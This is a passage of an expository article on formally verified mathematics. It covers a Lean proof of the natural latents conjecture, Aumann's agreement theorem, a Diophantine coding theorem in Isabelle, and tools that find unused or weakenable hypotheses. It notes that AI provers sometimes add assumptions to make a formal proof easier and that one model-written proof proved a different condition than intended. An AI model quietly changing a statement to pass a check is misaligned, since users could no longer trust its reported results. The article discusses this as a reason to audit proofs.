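The error to bound is the distance from S to R. The triangle inequality enters here, and only here:

δ(S,R) ≤ δ(S,P) + δ(P,Q) + δ(Q,R) ≤ √ε2 + √ε1 + √ε2.

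The assumptions bound the first two distances. For the third, averaging P over the possible values of y for each x gives Q, and averaging S in the same way gives R. Averaging never increases the divergence, so Q and R are at most as far apart as P and S. Adding the three bounds and squaring gives (√ε1 + 2√ε2)², which is 9ε if both errors equal ε, so the old constant holds for the new measure.

The same argument bounds the new mediation error by (√ε_med + 2√ε2)². An elementary inequality then shows that none of the three new errors exceeds

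5(ε1 + ε2 + ε_med).

For the detectors, the JS error rises from 3.4 to 10.3 in the table's units. The ratio is again about 3 and stays there however rare the alarms become.

Lorell acknowledged that the Jensen–Shannon divergence looks ad hoc next to KL, and left open whether the theory should switch to it. The rest of the 2025 argument and the translation bounds use KL and entropy, so repairing a lemma with Jensen–Shannon doesn't automatically repair a theorem that needs the KL version.

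A reader's comment on Lorell's repair explains well why KL failed. The lemma's assumptions weight each error by the original distribution, but its conclusion uses the resampled one, so outcomes that were rare before resampling can count for far more.

Wentworth and Lorell had already proved a KL inequality that keeps the original weights:

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

For the detectors, both sides are 19.9, but the resampled latent's own error, D(S‖R), is 192. The logarithm for Y sounding alone is equally large in D(S‖R) and D(P‖R), but its weight in D(P‖R) is zero because L never marks a fire when Y sounds alone.

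### What numerical searches suggested about the conjecture

The conjecture was still open. Gillen and Harwood turned to the simplest deterministic latents, which exist for every pair X and Y. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information I(X;Y), the number of bits that X reveals about Y. A latent that copies X has no mediation error, and its redundancy error is H(X|Y). Similarly, a latent that copies Y has only a redundancy error, H(Y|X). So some deterministic latent always has an error no larger than the smallest of these three quantities.

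They hoped to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least a fixed fraction of that minimum, which would have proved the conjecture. A comment on their post gives a counterexample to this bound. Let X and Y be random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, so their error is zero, but I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are each k bits.

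The counter-model rules out only the proof strategy. The conjecture could still be true, and their searches supported it. For pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For three-valued variables, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. They wrote in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

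### The Lean proof

It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, after about a month of work with large language models. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values and for every latent L, some function D of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|D) + H(D|X) + H(D|Y) ≤ C·(ε_med + ε1 + ε2).

The errors on the right are the original KL errors, and the first term on the left is D's mediation error. The proof doesn't use the resampling lemma. It also covers distributions with zero probabilities, which the 2025 proof excluded. Wentworth and Lorell said at the time that this restriction was for mathematical convenience and that they expected to be able to drop it. It was a tractability assumption in the sense defined earlier, and the new theorem confirms that it wasn't needed.

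Lorell's first value of C was 1771. Others, again with AI models' help, reduced it to 698 and then to 96. Numerical searches had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.82 or 1.84, but a Lean proof then showed that it is at least 1.948. Numerical search had therefore underestimated the worst case twice, first for the lemma and then for the theorem. A search can refute a bound by finding a larger value, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

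A smaller C gives a stronger lower bound on the error for a particular system. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y equal X except with probability q = 0.1, when it takes the opposite value. The best deterministic latent copies X and has a total error of 0.469 bits. By the theorem, no latent of any kind can have a total error below 0.469/C. This bound is 0.00026 bits for C = 1771, which is nearly useless, and still only 0.0049 bits for C = 96.

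AI systems sometimes add an assumption to make a formal proof easier, so people had to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Before the announcement, another researcher had written a separate formalization of the conjecture by hand. A short piece of code connecting the two showed that Lorell's proof also proves that version. The researcher also ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate tricks.

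Two slips show that such comparisons are worth the effort. When the constant 698 first appeared, the Lean files contained a proof of it, but the main theorem that other files would import still had 1771. And a proof for any number of observables, written mostly by GPT 5.6, initially covered a different condition from the one its human author wanted. It dealt with latents that one can still recover after dropping any one observable, whereas the author had meant latents that one can recover from any single observable. The two conditions coincide in the original theorem because it has only two observables. The author noticed the difference after announcing the result and then extended the proof to both conditions.

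### A stronger statement that fails

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so D may mediate less well than L if its other errors are small enough to keep the sum within the bound. One of the researchers wanted a cleaner result, in which D mediates at least as well as L and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times those of L. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version.

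It uses the same coin source with q = 0.1. With probability λ = 0.1 the latent L reveals X, and otherwise it is blank. Knowing Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, and the mutual information of X and Y is 0.531 bits. L therefore has these errors:

- ε_med = 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits, because X and Y are as dependent as ever when L is blank.
- ε2 = 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits, because L reveals X one time in ten.
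- ε1 = 0, because L tells someone who knows X nothing about Y.

A deterministic D with a mediation error of at most 0.478 can't be constant, because a constant D has an error of 0.531. It must therefore give different labels to some of the four pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0). If the pairs are placed around a circle in this order, neighbours share a value of X or of Y. The label must change at least twice around the circle, since it has to return to where it started. Each change adds at least 0.469/2 bits to H(D|X) + H(D|Y), because the shared value doesn't determine the label. The total is at least 0.469 bits, and copying X achieves it.

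The lowest redundancy error of any qualifying D is therefore 0.469 bits, compared with 0.047 for L. The ratio is 10 here and 1/λ in general, so it grows without limit as λ shrinks, and no constant can bound it.

The counterexample doesn't refute the summed form. L's errors add up to 0.525 bits, while those of the deterministic latent that copies X add up to 0.469. For every q and λ in this family, L's total error is a weighted average of the totals for the constant and the copy, so at least one of those two does at least as well as L.

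This also shows that the stronger version fails because a stochastic latent can choose randomly between copying X and being constant, and so reach any compromise between their errors, while a deterministic latent has to pick one. Allowing D a little more mediation error than L removes the problem. If D's may be 0.054 bits higher, the constant latent qualifies and has no redundancy error. If D's may be up to twice L's, the ratio in this family never exceeds 2.

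### What a proof nobody has read explains

Lorell decided not to write the Lean proof out in prose, judging it unsuitable for human readers, and hadn't studied its internals closely. The machine-checked theorem is still more secure than the 2025 version, which several people had read carefully. Informal AI proofs had not offered that security. Another researcher had spent about two weeks asking Claude Fable for a proof and got one, but gave up because the model kept finding and repairing flaws in it during formalization.

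The check doesn't supply a trace that a person can learn from. If someone deleted a hypothesis, any error Lean reported might be at a step that means nothing to a reader.

Counter-models don't require a readable proof. For the coin source with q = 0.1, three trivial latents are enough to test the three errors on the right-hand side:

| Latent | ε_med | ε1 | ε2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
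| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Copy of Y | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |

If you drop any one of the three errors from the theorem, one of these latents makes the right-hand side zero. The left-hand side is at least 0.469 for this source, so the inequality fails for every C. All three errors are therefore necessary, and readers can see this without opening the Lean files.

C doesn't depend on how many values X and Y have, which suggests that the result doesn't need the assumption that they have finitely many, but no proof or counter-model for the infinite case has settled this.

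The theorem also guarantees that a good D exists but doesn't show how to construct one. For small systems, one can try every way of grouping the pairs (x,y), but the number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for two binary variables to 21,147 for two three-valued ones. Lorell therefore wants a constructive proof, as well as a smaller constant.

The two goals may be connected. In the discussion of the result, one participant argued that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with the problem. A proof with a nearly optimal constant can't lose much at any step, so its steps would have to follow what happens in the worst cases.

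## Aumann's agreement theorem in Lean

Aumann's agreement theorem has a three-step proof that economists have taught for fifty years, whereas probably nobody will ever trace the Lean proof about natural latents by hand. A Harvard economist and an AI company formalized Aumann's proof in Lean in 2026. The proof is correct, although a business magazine covering the formalization reported that it had been broken all along. The discussion did produce a weaker version of the theorem's best-known assumption, but this version is equivalent to the conclusion.

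The economist Robert Aumann published the theorem in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal, however different their evidence is.

### The theorem and its proof

The model has a finite set of states, one of which is the true one, and an event is a set of states. Each agent i has a *prior* μi, which gives every state a probability, and a *partition*, which divides the states into non-overlapping cells. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state. In a cell P, the *posterior* for an event E is μi(E|P) = μi(E ∩ P)/μi(P), so every cell must have positive probability. An agent *knows* an event if the event contains the agent's whole current cell.

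An event is *common knowledge* if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Aumann replaced this endless list with a single set. As CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026) explains, he identified what the agents commonly know with the *meet* of their partitions, the finest partition that is coarser than both. Each cell of the meet is a union of agent 1's cells and also a union of agent 2's cells. Let C be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. An event is common knowledge if it contains C.

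The theorem assumes that μ1 = μ2 and that it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for E is a and agent 2's is b. Its conclusion is that a = b.

1. By common knowledge, agent 1's posterior is a everywhere in C. So μ1(E ∩ P) = a·μ1(P) for each of agent 1's cells P inside C.
2. These cells make up C, so adding the equations gives μ1(E ∩ C) = a·μ1(C), which means that μ1(E|C) = a. In the same way, μ2(E|C) = b.
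3. The priors are the same, so μ1(E|C) = μ2(E|C), and therefore a = b.

The common prior enters only in step 3. The first two steps work for any two priors.

### Testing the common prior and common knowledge

This example has four states, the event E = {1, 4}, and the partitions {1,2}, {3,4} for agent 1 and {1,3}, {2,4} for agent 2. C is the set of all four states, because no other nonempty set is a union of whole cells for both agents. Agent 1 has a uniform prior, so its posterior for E is 1/2 in either cell. The table shows the results for different priors of agent 2.

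| Agent 2's prior on states 1 to 4 | Posterior in {1,3} | Posterior in {2,4} | μ2(E\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The second row is a counter-model in which the agents have no common prior. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 at every state and agent 2's is 3/4 at every state, so both are common knowledge. Agent 1 could sell agent 2 a ticket for 5/8 that pays 1 if E is true. Each would expect to gain 1/8 and would know that the other expected the same. Economists care about the theorem partly because it rules out such bets between people with a common prior.

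In the third row the priors differ, but the agents still agree. So although the theorem can't simply drop the common prior assumption, a weaker assumption can be enough. In the fourth row agent 2's posterior depends on the cell, so it isn't common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also needs the posteriors to be common knowledge, and it isn't enough for each agent to know the other's. Suppose both agents have the uniform prior, agent 2's partition is changed to {1,2,3}, {4}, and the true state is 1. Agent 1's posterior for E is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3. Agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior because it is 1/3 at states 1 and 2, the only states agent 1 considers possible. Agent 2 knows agent 1's posterior because it is 1/2 everywhere. But the posteriors aren't common knowledge, because agent 2 can't rule out state 3, and at state 3 agent 1 couldn't rule out state 4, where agent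 2's posterior would be 1.

Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has a similar example, in which two people disagree and know that they disagree. Adding another level of knowledge doesn't rule out disagreement. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, agent 1 has the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9}, agent 2 has the cells {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}, and E is {1,5,9}. At state 1, agent 1's posterior for E is 1/3 and agent 2's is 1/4. Each agent knows both numbers, and agent 2 also knows that agent 1 knows them.

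### Was the proof broken?

Scott Kominers of Harvard Business School and the company Axiom Math formalized the theorem for the paper *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally: Aumann's Theorem and Assumption Accounting in Lean*. Axiom Math's system AxiomProver writes proofs in Lean. The public files in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* include AxiomProver's inputs and outputs for two theorems, and a version of Aumann's theorem that people cleaned up by hand. With the inputs, readers can compare the statement AxiomProver received with the one it finally proved.

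Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* that the system had flagged "an assumption Aumann stated but never actually proved". Fortune later changed "a broken proof" in the headline to "an unproven proof" and added a remark by Kominers that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized".

A proof is broken if one of its steps doesn't follow, as in the original convergence proof for Adam. All three steps above follow from the definitions, and Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, quoted a saying to Fortune that a proof is wrong if nobody can formalize it, and this proof passes that test.

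The word "unproven" is no more accurate, because Bonanno had published a proof in an appendix in 2015. Both versions of the article nevertheless state that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem before Axiom did. The original also listed the merger guidelines used in antitrust cases among the results that rested on unexamined foundations, but the revised sentence omits them.

What did the system flag, then? Neither version of the article names the statement, and Fortune's description is odd, because a theorem's author doesn't have to prove its assumptions. It probably refers to a supporting fact that Aumann used without a full proof. Kominers told Fortune that "these structures were never taught", which would fit the link between the meet and the endless list of who knows what. This link is easy to prove:

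- Call a state *reachable* if a chain of moves leads to it from the true state, where each move stays inside one cell of one agent.
- Both agents know an event if it contains every state at most one move away. Both know that both know it if it contains every state at most two moves away, and so on. The whole list therefore requires the event to contain every reachable state.
- The reachable states are a union of whole cells for each agent, since one more move leads anywhere in a cell. Any other such union that contains the true state must contain them all. So they are exactly C.

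If this is the gap, it is in the exposition. The three-step proof doesn't use the missing part, because it defines common knowledge by the meet. The gap matters for the claim that the theorem is about common knowledge in the ordinary sense.

### Accounting for assumptions

The paper's subtitle calls its approach "assumption accounting", which suggests a record of what each part of the proof relies on. Lean's command for listing axioms provides only part of that record, since it would never list a common prior. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a separate project in game theory, turns the command's output for its 56 declarations into an automatic test, so that a new axiom can't be added unnoticed.

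It may not appear among the hypotheses either. The natural way to write the theorem in Lean is with a single variable μ for both agents. The priors are then the same because the same letter appears twice, and there is no hypothesis to delete. To test the common prior, somebody first has to rewrite the statement with two priors and add μ1 = μ2 as a separate hypothesis. (Mathlib's version of Markov's inequality hid non-negativity in the type of the function in much the same way.)

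The single letter also hides a second assumption, that the agents commonly know which prior they share. This is one of four assumptions that Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found that Aumann's proof uses but his informal statement doesn't mention. The other three are that the agents commonly know that both update by conditioning on what they learn, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that the agents learn only truths. Lederman objects that the usual arguments for such assumptions show at most that they hold at the actual state, while the proof needs them to hold at other states too.

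The four-state model can illustrate the first assumption. Let each agent's prior depend on the agent's cell:

- Agent 1 has the prior (3, 3, 1, 1)/8 in the cell {1,2} and (1, 1, 3, 3)/8 in {3,4}.
- Agent 2 has the prior (3, 3, 1, 1)/8 in the cell {1,3} and (1, 1, 3, 3)/8 in {2,4}.

If the true state is 1, the two agents have a common prior. They still agree to disagree, because agent 1's posterior for E is 1/2 at every state and agent 2's is 3/4 at every state. Neither agent knows that the prior is common. Agent 1 can't rule out state 2, where agent 2 would have the other prior, and agent 2 can't rule out state 3, where agent 1 would. The proof fails at step 2, which adds up an agent's cells using one prior for all of them.

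A ledger for the three-step proof therefore needs at least four entries:

| Assumption | Where it enters | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell has positive probability | Definition of the posterior | Some posteriors are undefined |
| The posteriors are common knowledge | Step 1 | 1/2 against 1/3 |
| Each agent's prior is the same at every state | Step 2 | 1/2 against 3/4 at state 1 |
| The two agents have the same prior | Step 3 | 1/2 against 3/4 |

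Lederman's paper also counts against Fortune's claim that nobody had formally examined the foundations, unless "formally" means in a proof assistant. The CREST workshop marking the fiftieth anniversary of the theorem lists work since the 1980s on relaxing its assumptions.

### A weaker condition that is the conclusion

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the Lean proof at that workshop. In a comment on his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the reader Michael Frank Martin called the formalization "very provocative" for bringing out implicit assumptions. Aaronson asked what it had taught anyone that wasn't already well known. He pointed out that people had understood for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior and that agents with different priors can disagree.

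Martin answered that the common prior is stronger than the theorem needs. By his account, the formalization reduces it to a single equation,

μ1(E|C) = μ2(E|C).

The agents need to agree only on the probability of E given what is common knowledge. They can differ about everything else.

Martin is right that this is enough, because step 3 uses the common prior only to get this equation. The equation also explains the table, since it holds in the third row, where the priors differ but the posteriors agree, and fails in the second.

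However, steps 1 and 2 showed, without any assumption linking the two priors, that μ1(E|C) = a and μ2(E|C) = b. Given common knowledge of the posteriors, the equation therefore reduces to a = b. The weakened theorem assumes its own conclusion, that the two posteriors are equal. To check the condition, two people would each have to work out the probability of E given only what they commonly know. By step 2, that probability is the posterior each already has, so they would be comparing their posteriors.

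The equation is trivial only because of the other assumptions. In the table's fourth row, the equation holds, but agent 1's posterior is 1/2 while agent 2's is either 3/4 or 1/3.

The same thing happened with Markov's inequality and Cauchy's theorem, for a general reason. Suppose a theorem derives a conclusion B from an assumption A together with other assumptions H. Any replacement for A that, with H, still proves B must imply the statement "if H, then B". That statement and H are already enough to prove B, so it is the weakest possible replacement for A in every theorem. Given H, it is equivalent to B.

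"Stronger than needed" is therefore a mild criticism, because it applies to every assumption that isn't equivalent to the conclusion given the other assumptions, and that includes nearly every assumption worth making. So Martin's reply doesn't really answer Aaronson's question. The equation is visible in the pencil-and-paper proof, which computes μ(E|C) twice, and Martin himself went on to ask whether all this had been well understood before. Lean adds certainty that the steps are complete, and some pressure to write down separately what the single letter μ combines.

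### Weakenings that stop earlier

Some useful conditions are weaker than the common prior but stronger than the trivial equation. The simplest requires only that the priors agree after conditioning on C, so the agents may differ about states that they commonly know to be false. The condition gives agreement on every event whose posteriors are common knowledge, and it does not mention E.

The third row of the table suggests a weaker condition than a common prior. In that row, agent 2's prior differs from the uniform one even inside C, but only in the weights it gives to agent 2's own cells, 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 1/2 each. Those weights stop mattering once agent 2 learns which cell is the true one, so agent 2's posterior for every event is the same as under the uniform prior. It is therefore enough that some single prior could have produced both agents' posteriors, whatever priors they started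 with, because the original theorem then applies to that prior. This makes the row weaker evidence against the need for a common prior than it first appears.

Weakening the assumption beyond this condition gains much less, because the last step gets agreement about one event by assuming agreement about that event. Suppose neither agent has any private information, and their priors on three states are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). No single prior could have produced both. They agree about state 1, as Martin's equation requires, but they give state 2 probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3, and both numbers are common knowledge.

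Other work changes the framework instead. Brandenburger (2026) starts from conditional probabilities, as the mathematician Alfréd Rényi did, and obtains an agreement theorem without requiring a common prior, partitions, knowledge operators or positive probabilities. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) replaces classical probability with quantum theory and more general theories, provided that knowledge and conditioning are well defined in them. That condition matters for another of Martin's suggestions, that two observers who describe a quantum system in incompatible ways may have no common cell C, in which case nobody could state his equation.

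The second theorem in Axiom's files uses a weaker version of common knowledge, which replaces knowledge with *p-belief*. An agent p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. The posteriors a and b are common p-belief if the true state lies in some event D such that, at every state in D, the posteriors are a and b and both agents give D a probability of at least p.

With a common prior μ, a short argument bounds the disagreement. Let x be μ(E|D), and put together all of agent 1's cells that overlap D. In their union, E has probability a and D has some probability c, which is at least p. If y is the probability of E in the part of the union outside D, then

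a = c·x + (1 − c)·y.

Since y is between 0 and 1, a lies between p·x and p·x + (1 − p). The same bounds hold for b, with the same x, and this is the only step that uses the common prior. The two posteriors therefore differ by at most 1 − p.

At p = 1 this is Aumann's theorem. At p = 0.99 the agents can disagree by at most one percentage point. In the earlier example with posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3, one can take D = {1,2,3}. At state 3 agent 1 gives D a probability of 1/2, so the bound allows a difference of up to 1/2. The actual difference is 1/6.

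## Deleting a hypothesis and rechecking: a theorem on Diophantine equations in Isabelle

Bayer, David and colleagues (2025) developed the proof in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* on paper and in Isabelle at the same time, so they could still change its assumptions, whereas Aumann's theorem was already fifty years old when people formalized it in Lean. One experiment showed that an assumption in the Diophantine proof, taken from an earlier paper, was unnecessary. The experiment was quick, but it relied on a formal proof that grew to 20,000 lines, written by a group that included thirteen students and met for two years.

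A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as x² − 2y² = 1, whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a co-author of the 2025 paper, completed the proof that no such method exists.

People then asked how complicated the equations have to be for this to hold. Sun (2017) proved in *Further Results on Hilbert's Tenth Problem* that eleven integer unknowns are enough, but did not work out the degree, the highest total power in the equation. Bayer and colleagues showed that a degree of about 1.7 × 10⁶³ is enough with eleven unknowns. Sun (2026) has since reduced the number of unknowns to ten in *Ten Unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Integers*. The degree for ten unknowns has not yet been calculated.

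### The inherited assumption

The first main step of the proof is a coding theorem, which replaces all the unknowns in a polynomial equation P = 0 with a single divisibility condition. The polynomial P has a known number a and any number of unknowns, and the theorem packs the unknowns into a single large number g, much as 3007 can store 3 and 7. The equation has a solution with every unknown below a bound b exactly when, for some g in a certain range, Y divides the binomial coefficient "2X choose X", where X and Y are polynomials in a, g and another integer, f.

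The bound is b = 1 + 3(2a + 1)f. Apart from a technical condition on P, the theorem originally had these assumptions:

- a is not negative.
- f is not zero.
- b is a power of two.
- b is a perfect square.

The proof tests for solutions by counting carries in binary addition, so it requires a power of two. The perfect-square assumption comes from Sun, whose version allows any prime p in place of 2 and has b = 1 + (p² − 1)(ap + 1)f. Sun's proof uses this assumption only to show that f is positive, because a square can't be negative and so f can't be either. The proof uses the assumption that b is a power of p only later.

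The size estimates in the proof depend on the sign of f. If f is negative, so is b, and there are no whole numbers from 0 up to b for the unknowns to take.

### Delete, recheck, repair

In their retrospective, Bayer and colleagues describe the experiment roughly like this:

1. They noticed that the proof might not need squareness and deleted it from the formal statement.
2. Isabelle flagged the places that had used it.
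3. At each of these places, they had Isabelle's automation try to prove the same intermediate claim from the facts that were left. It quickly succeeded every time.

The published proof shows why this works. A power of two is positive, so b is positive. Since b = 1 + 3(2a + 1)f and f isn't zero, f must be positive too, which is all Sun's argument needed squareness for.

A remark next to the theorem gives a slightly different account, in which Isabelle still accepted the whole proof after the deletion. That would mean no step had used the assumption. The two accounts differ on whether the proof used squareness, but in both the theorem doesn't need it.

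If b is a power of two, it is automatically a perfect square, which the experiment did not show. Powers of two leave the remainders 1, 2, 1, 2, … when divided by 3, and b always leaves the remainder 1, so its exponent must be even. With a = 0, for example, b can be 4, 16 or 64, but not 2 or 8. The same argument works for Sun's primes, because powers of p alternate between the remainders 1 and p when divided by p² − 1.

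The deleted assumption therefore followed from the remaining ones. Users of the new theorem have one less condition to check, but it covers exactly the same cases as the old one, so it still doesn't apply when b isn't a square.

The rest of the paper also still needs the condition that b is a square. The last main step builds one polynomial that encodes all the conditions, including this one. One direction of the proof starts from a solution of this polynomial, before b is known to be a power of two. It uses the fact that b is a square to show that f is positive, derives lower bounds on X and Y from that, and only then shows that b is a power of two. Using the power of two to show that f is positive would therefore be circular, which is a good reason for Sun to have kept the condition.

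Formalization also revealed missing assumptions in an early draft of the lemma with the lower bounds on X and Y. The draft did not state the lemma's exact conditions, and Isabelle's users found they couldn't prove it as written. One direction of another lemma unnecessarily assumed A > 0, though it holds for any integer A.

The largest correction was to the degree and was unrelated to assumptions. The companion paper *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) gives a degree of about 1.16 × 10⁶³, while the current figure is 1.68 × 10⁶³. Bayer and colleagues explain that the numbers in their first publication were wrong because they had formalized the main construction but copied the degree bounds into another program by hand.

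### What Lean's linter can flag

A *linter* is a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. Lean's linter reports every named hypothesis that a proof never uses, without anybody having to delete anything. This is how Kirov found the two unused hypotheses in the exercise mentioned earlier. The exercise, from *Analysis I*, was about products of sets, where A × B is the set of all pairs with one member from A and one from B. A version in Lean looks like this:

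```lean
example {α β : Type*} {A C : Set α} {B D : Set β}
    (hA : A.Nonempty) (hB : B.Nonempty)
    (hC : C.Nonempty) (hD : D.Nonempty)
    (h : A ×ˢ B ⊆ C ×ˢ D) : A ⊆ C ∧ B ⊆ D := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hA
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hB
  exact ⟨fun x hx => (h (Set.mk_mem_prod hx hb)).1,
         fun y hy => (h (Set.mk_mem_prod ha hy)).2⟩
```

To show that a member x of A lies in C, the proof needs some b in B to form the pair (x, b), so it uses `hB`. It uses `hA` in the same way to show B ⊆ D. `hC` and `hD` don't appear in the proof, and the linter flags both.

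The hypothesis `hA` is needed. Let A be empty, B = {1}, C = {1} and D = {2}. Then A × B is empty, so it is contained in C × D, but B is not contained in D. Swapping the two factors shows that `hB` is also needed.

The two flagged hypotheses, `hC` and `hD`, are like squareness in the coding theorem in that the other hypotheses already imply them. If A and B aren't empty, A × B contains a pair, so C × D does too, and neither C nor D can be empty. Deleting `hC` and `hD` shortens the statement but doesn't extend the theorem to any new cases.

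In the discussion that Kirov started, Kyle Miller recalled a similar surprise. The linter showed that a long proof by cases never used any of the case assumptions, so half of the proof was unnecessary.

The linter finds only hypotheses that the proof never refers to. If a step in the proof of the coding theorem cited squareness, as described in the retrospective, this kind of check would not have reported it.

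### Weakening algebraic assumptions

Often the useful question is whether a weaker assumption would be enough. Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024) test this by hand on a standard theorem of linear algebra in *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*. An eigenvector of a linear map f is a nonzero vector x such that f(x) = μx for some scalar μ, called its eigenvalue. The theorem is that if x and y are eigenvectors of f with different eigenvalues, then ax + by = 0 only when a and b are both zero.

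The original version takes its scalars from a field, where one can divide by any nonzero number. But the proof never divides. Avigad and colleagues therefore replaced the field with a ring, which only guarantees addition, subtraction and multiplication, and looked at what broke:

- Lean rejected the first step of the calculation, which swaps the order of two scalars. Assuming that multiplication is commutative fixed this.
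- The last step still failed. It infers a = 0 from (μ − ν)·a·x = 0, where ν is the other eigenvalue. They added the assumption that a scalar times a vector is zero only if one of the two is zero.

Lean then accepted the more general theorem with the proof unchanged.

Counter-models show that both repairs were needed. To show this for the second, let the scalars be the integers, let the vectors be 0 and 1 with 1 + 1 = 0, and let f be the identity. Since 3·1 = 1 here, the vector 1 has both 1 and 3 as eigenvalues. Taking x = y = 1 gives x + y = 0 with a = b = 1. For commutativity, take the quaternions, where ij = −ji, and let f multiply every quaternion by i on the right. Then 1 and j are eigenvectors with eigenvalues i and −i, but j·1 − 1·j = 0.

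Several programs automate this kind of weakening. In Lean, an assumption such as "K is a field" is usually a *type class*, which Lean supplies in the background whenever a step needs it. The proof text doesn't name the assumption, so it is hard to see how much of it the proof uses. *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses*, which Best presented in 2021, describes a program that searches the fully expanded proof for type-class assumptions that are stronger than necessary.

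Alex Best's paper on type class generalization in Lean gives an example about two fields with a structure-preserving map from one to the other. One field has characteristic p if and only if the other does. (The characteristic is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if no number of them does.) The second field can be replaced by any ring with 1 ≠ 0, because a structure-preserving map from a field to such a ring never sends two different elements to the same place. The condition 1 ≠ 0 is necessary because the ring with a single element has characteristic 1.

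Gerbscheid (2025), in *Linter for generalizing type class hypotheses*, describes a simple tool of this kind, which checks whether a proof always uses an assumption through the same consequence. If a proof uses "K is a field" only to get "K is a commutative ring", the tool substitutes the weaker assumption and tests whether the result still type-checks in Lean. Gerbscheid warns that this doesn't always find the most general version. The package *AutoGeneralization* can repeat such steps until the statement stops changing, and Lean's kernel checks the result.

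In 2022 Riccardo Brasca recalled that running Best's tool on all of Mathlib had taken a few days. Many of the suggestions aren't worth adopting. Vlad Tsyrklevich, who built a version for the current Lean in 2025, gave the example of weakening the assumption of a single lemma deep inside a theory when everything around it still needs the stronger one.

Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers go beyond type classes in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* (2025). Their algorithm, which builds on work by Olivier Pons, can also replace specific constants in a theorem and turn the facts a proof uses about them into hypotheses. *Introducing Proof Generalization* demonstrates this with the theorem that √17 is irrational. If √17 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 17b², so 17 would divide a². Because 17 is prime, it would also divide a, which leads to a contradiction. The argument uses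 no special property of 17 except that it is prime, so it works for every prime.

The proof goes no further than this, but the theorem holds more generally. √8 is also irrational, although the key step fails for 8 because 8 divides 4² = 16 but doesn't divide 4. The weakest condition that makes a whole number's square root irrational is that the number isn't a perfect square, and finding that condition takes a different proof.

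### Searching for a counterexample instead

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, start from the other end. They drop a hypothesis from a proved theorem and train language models to find an example where the conclusion fails. Suppose the theorem says that every x with properties H₁ and H₂ has property C. Dropping H₁ gives the target

there is an x such that H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false.

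A Lean proof of this target shows that the theorem needs H₁, given H₂. For the product example without `hA`, the model has to find sets A, B, C and D such that B, C and D are non-empty and A × B ⊆ C × D, but at least one of A ⊆ C and B ⊆ D is false.

Such a target is easy to misstate. If "and" became "implies", any x without property H₂ would satisfy it and prove nothing. Li and colleagues thank a reader for finding an error in their formulation, but don't say what the error was.

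They first removed hypotheses that Lean reported as unused, since dropping those could not produce a counterexample. They then made about 575,000 problems from 321,929 proved statements, taking less than a second per statement. They acknowledge that a used hypothesis may still be unnecessary, so some of these problems have no solution.

Li and colleagues used two fairly small models in training. An 8-billion-parameter model proposes a counterexample, and a 7-billion-parameter model writes the Lean proof. Because most early attempts fail, rewarding only complete success would give the models little to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward for proving that the proposed example violates the dropped hypothesis, as every genuine counterexample must. The reward is 0.8 for the complete proof and 0.2 for this partial one. In the product example, the partial reward steers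 the search towards an empty A.

On 3,000 problems held back for validation, the second reward raised the success rate from 43% to 49% with one attempt and from 47% to 54% with nine. So in at least about 54% of these problems, the theorem needed the dropped hypothesis. For the rest, the failures don't show whether the hypothesis was unnecessary or the models missed a counterexample.

Li and colleagues also built three benchmarks. The table gives the number of problems solved, with the best of nine other models in each column for comparison.

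| Benchmark | Problems | Best other model, 1 attempt | Trained models, 1 attempt | Best other model, 9 attempts | Trained models, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
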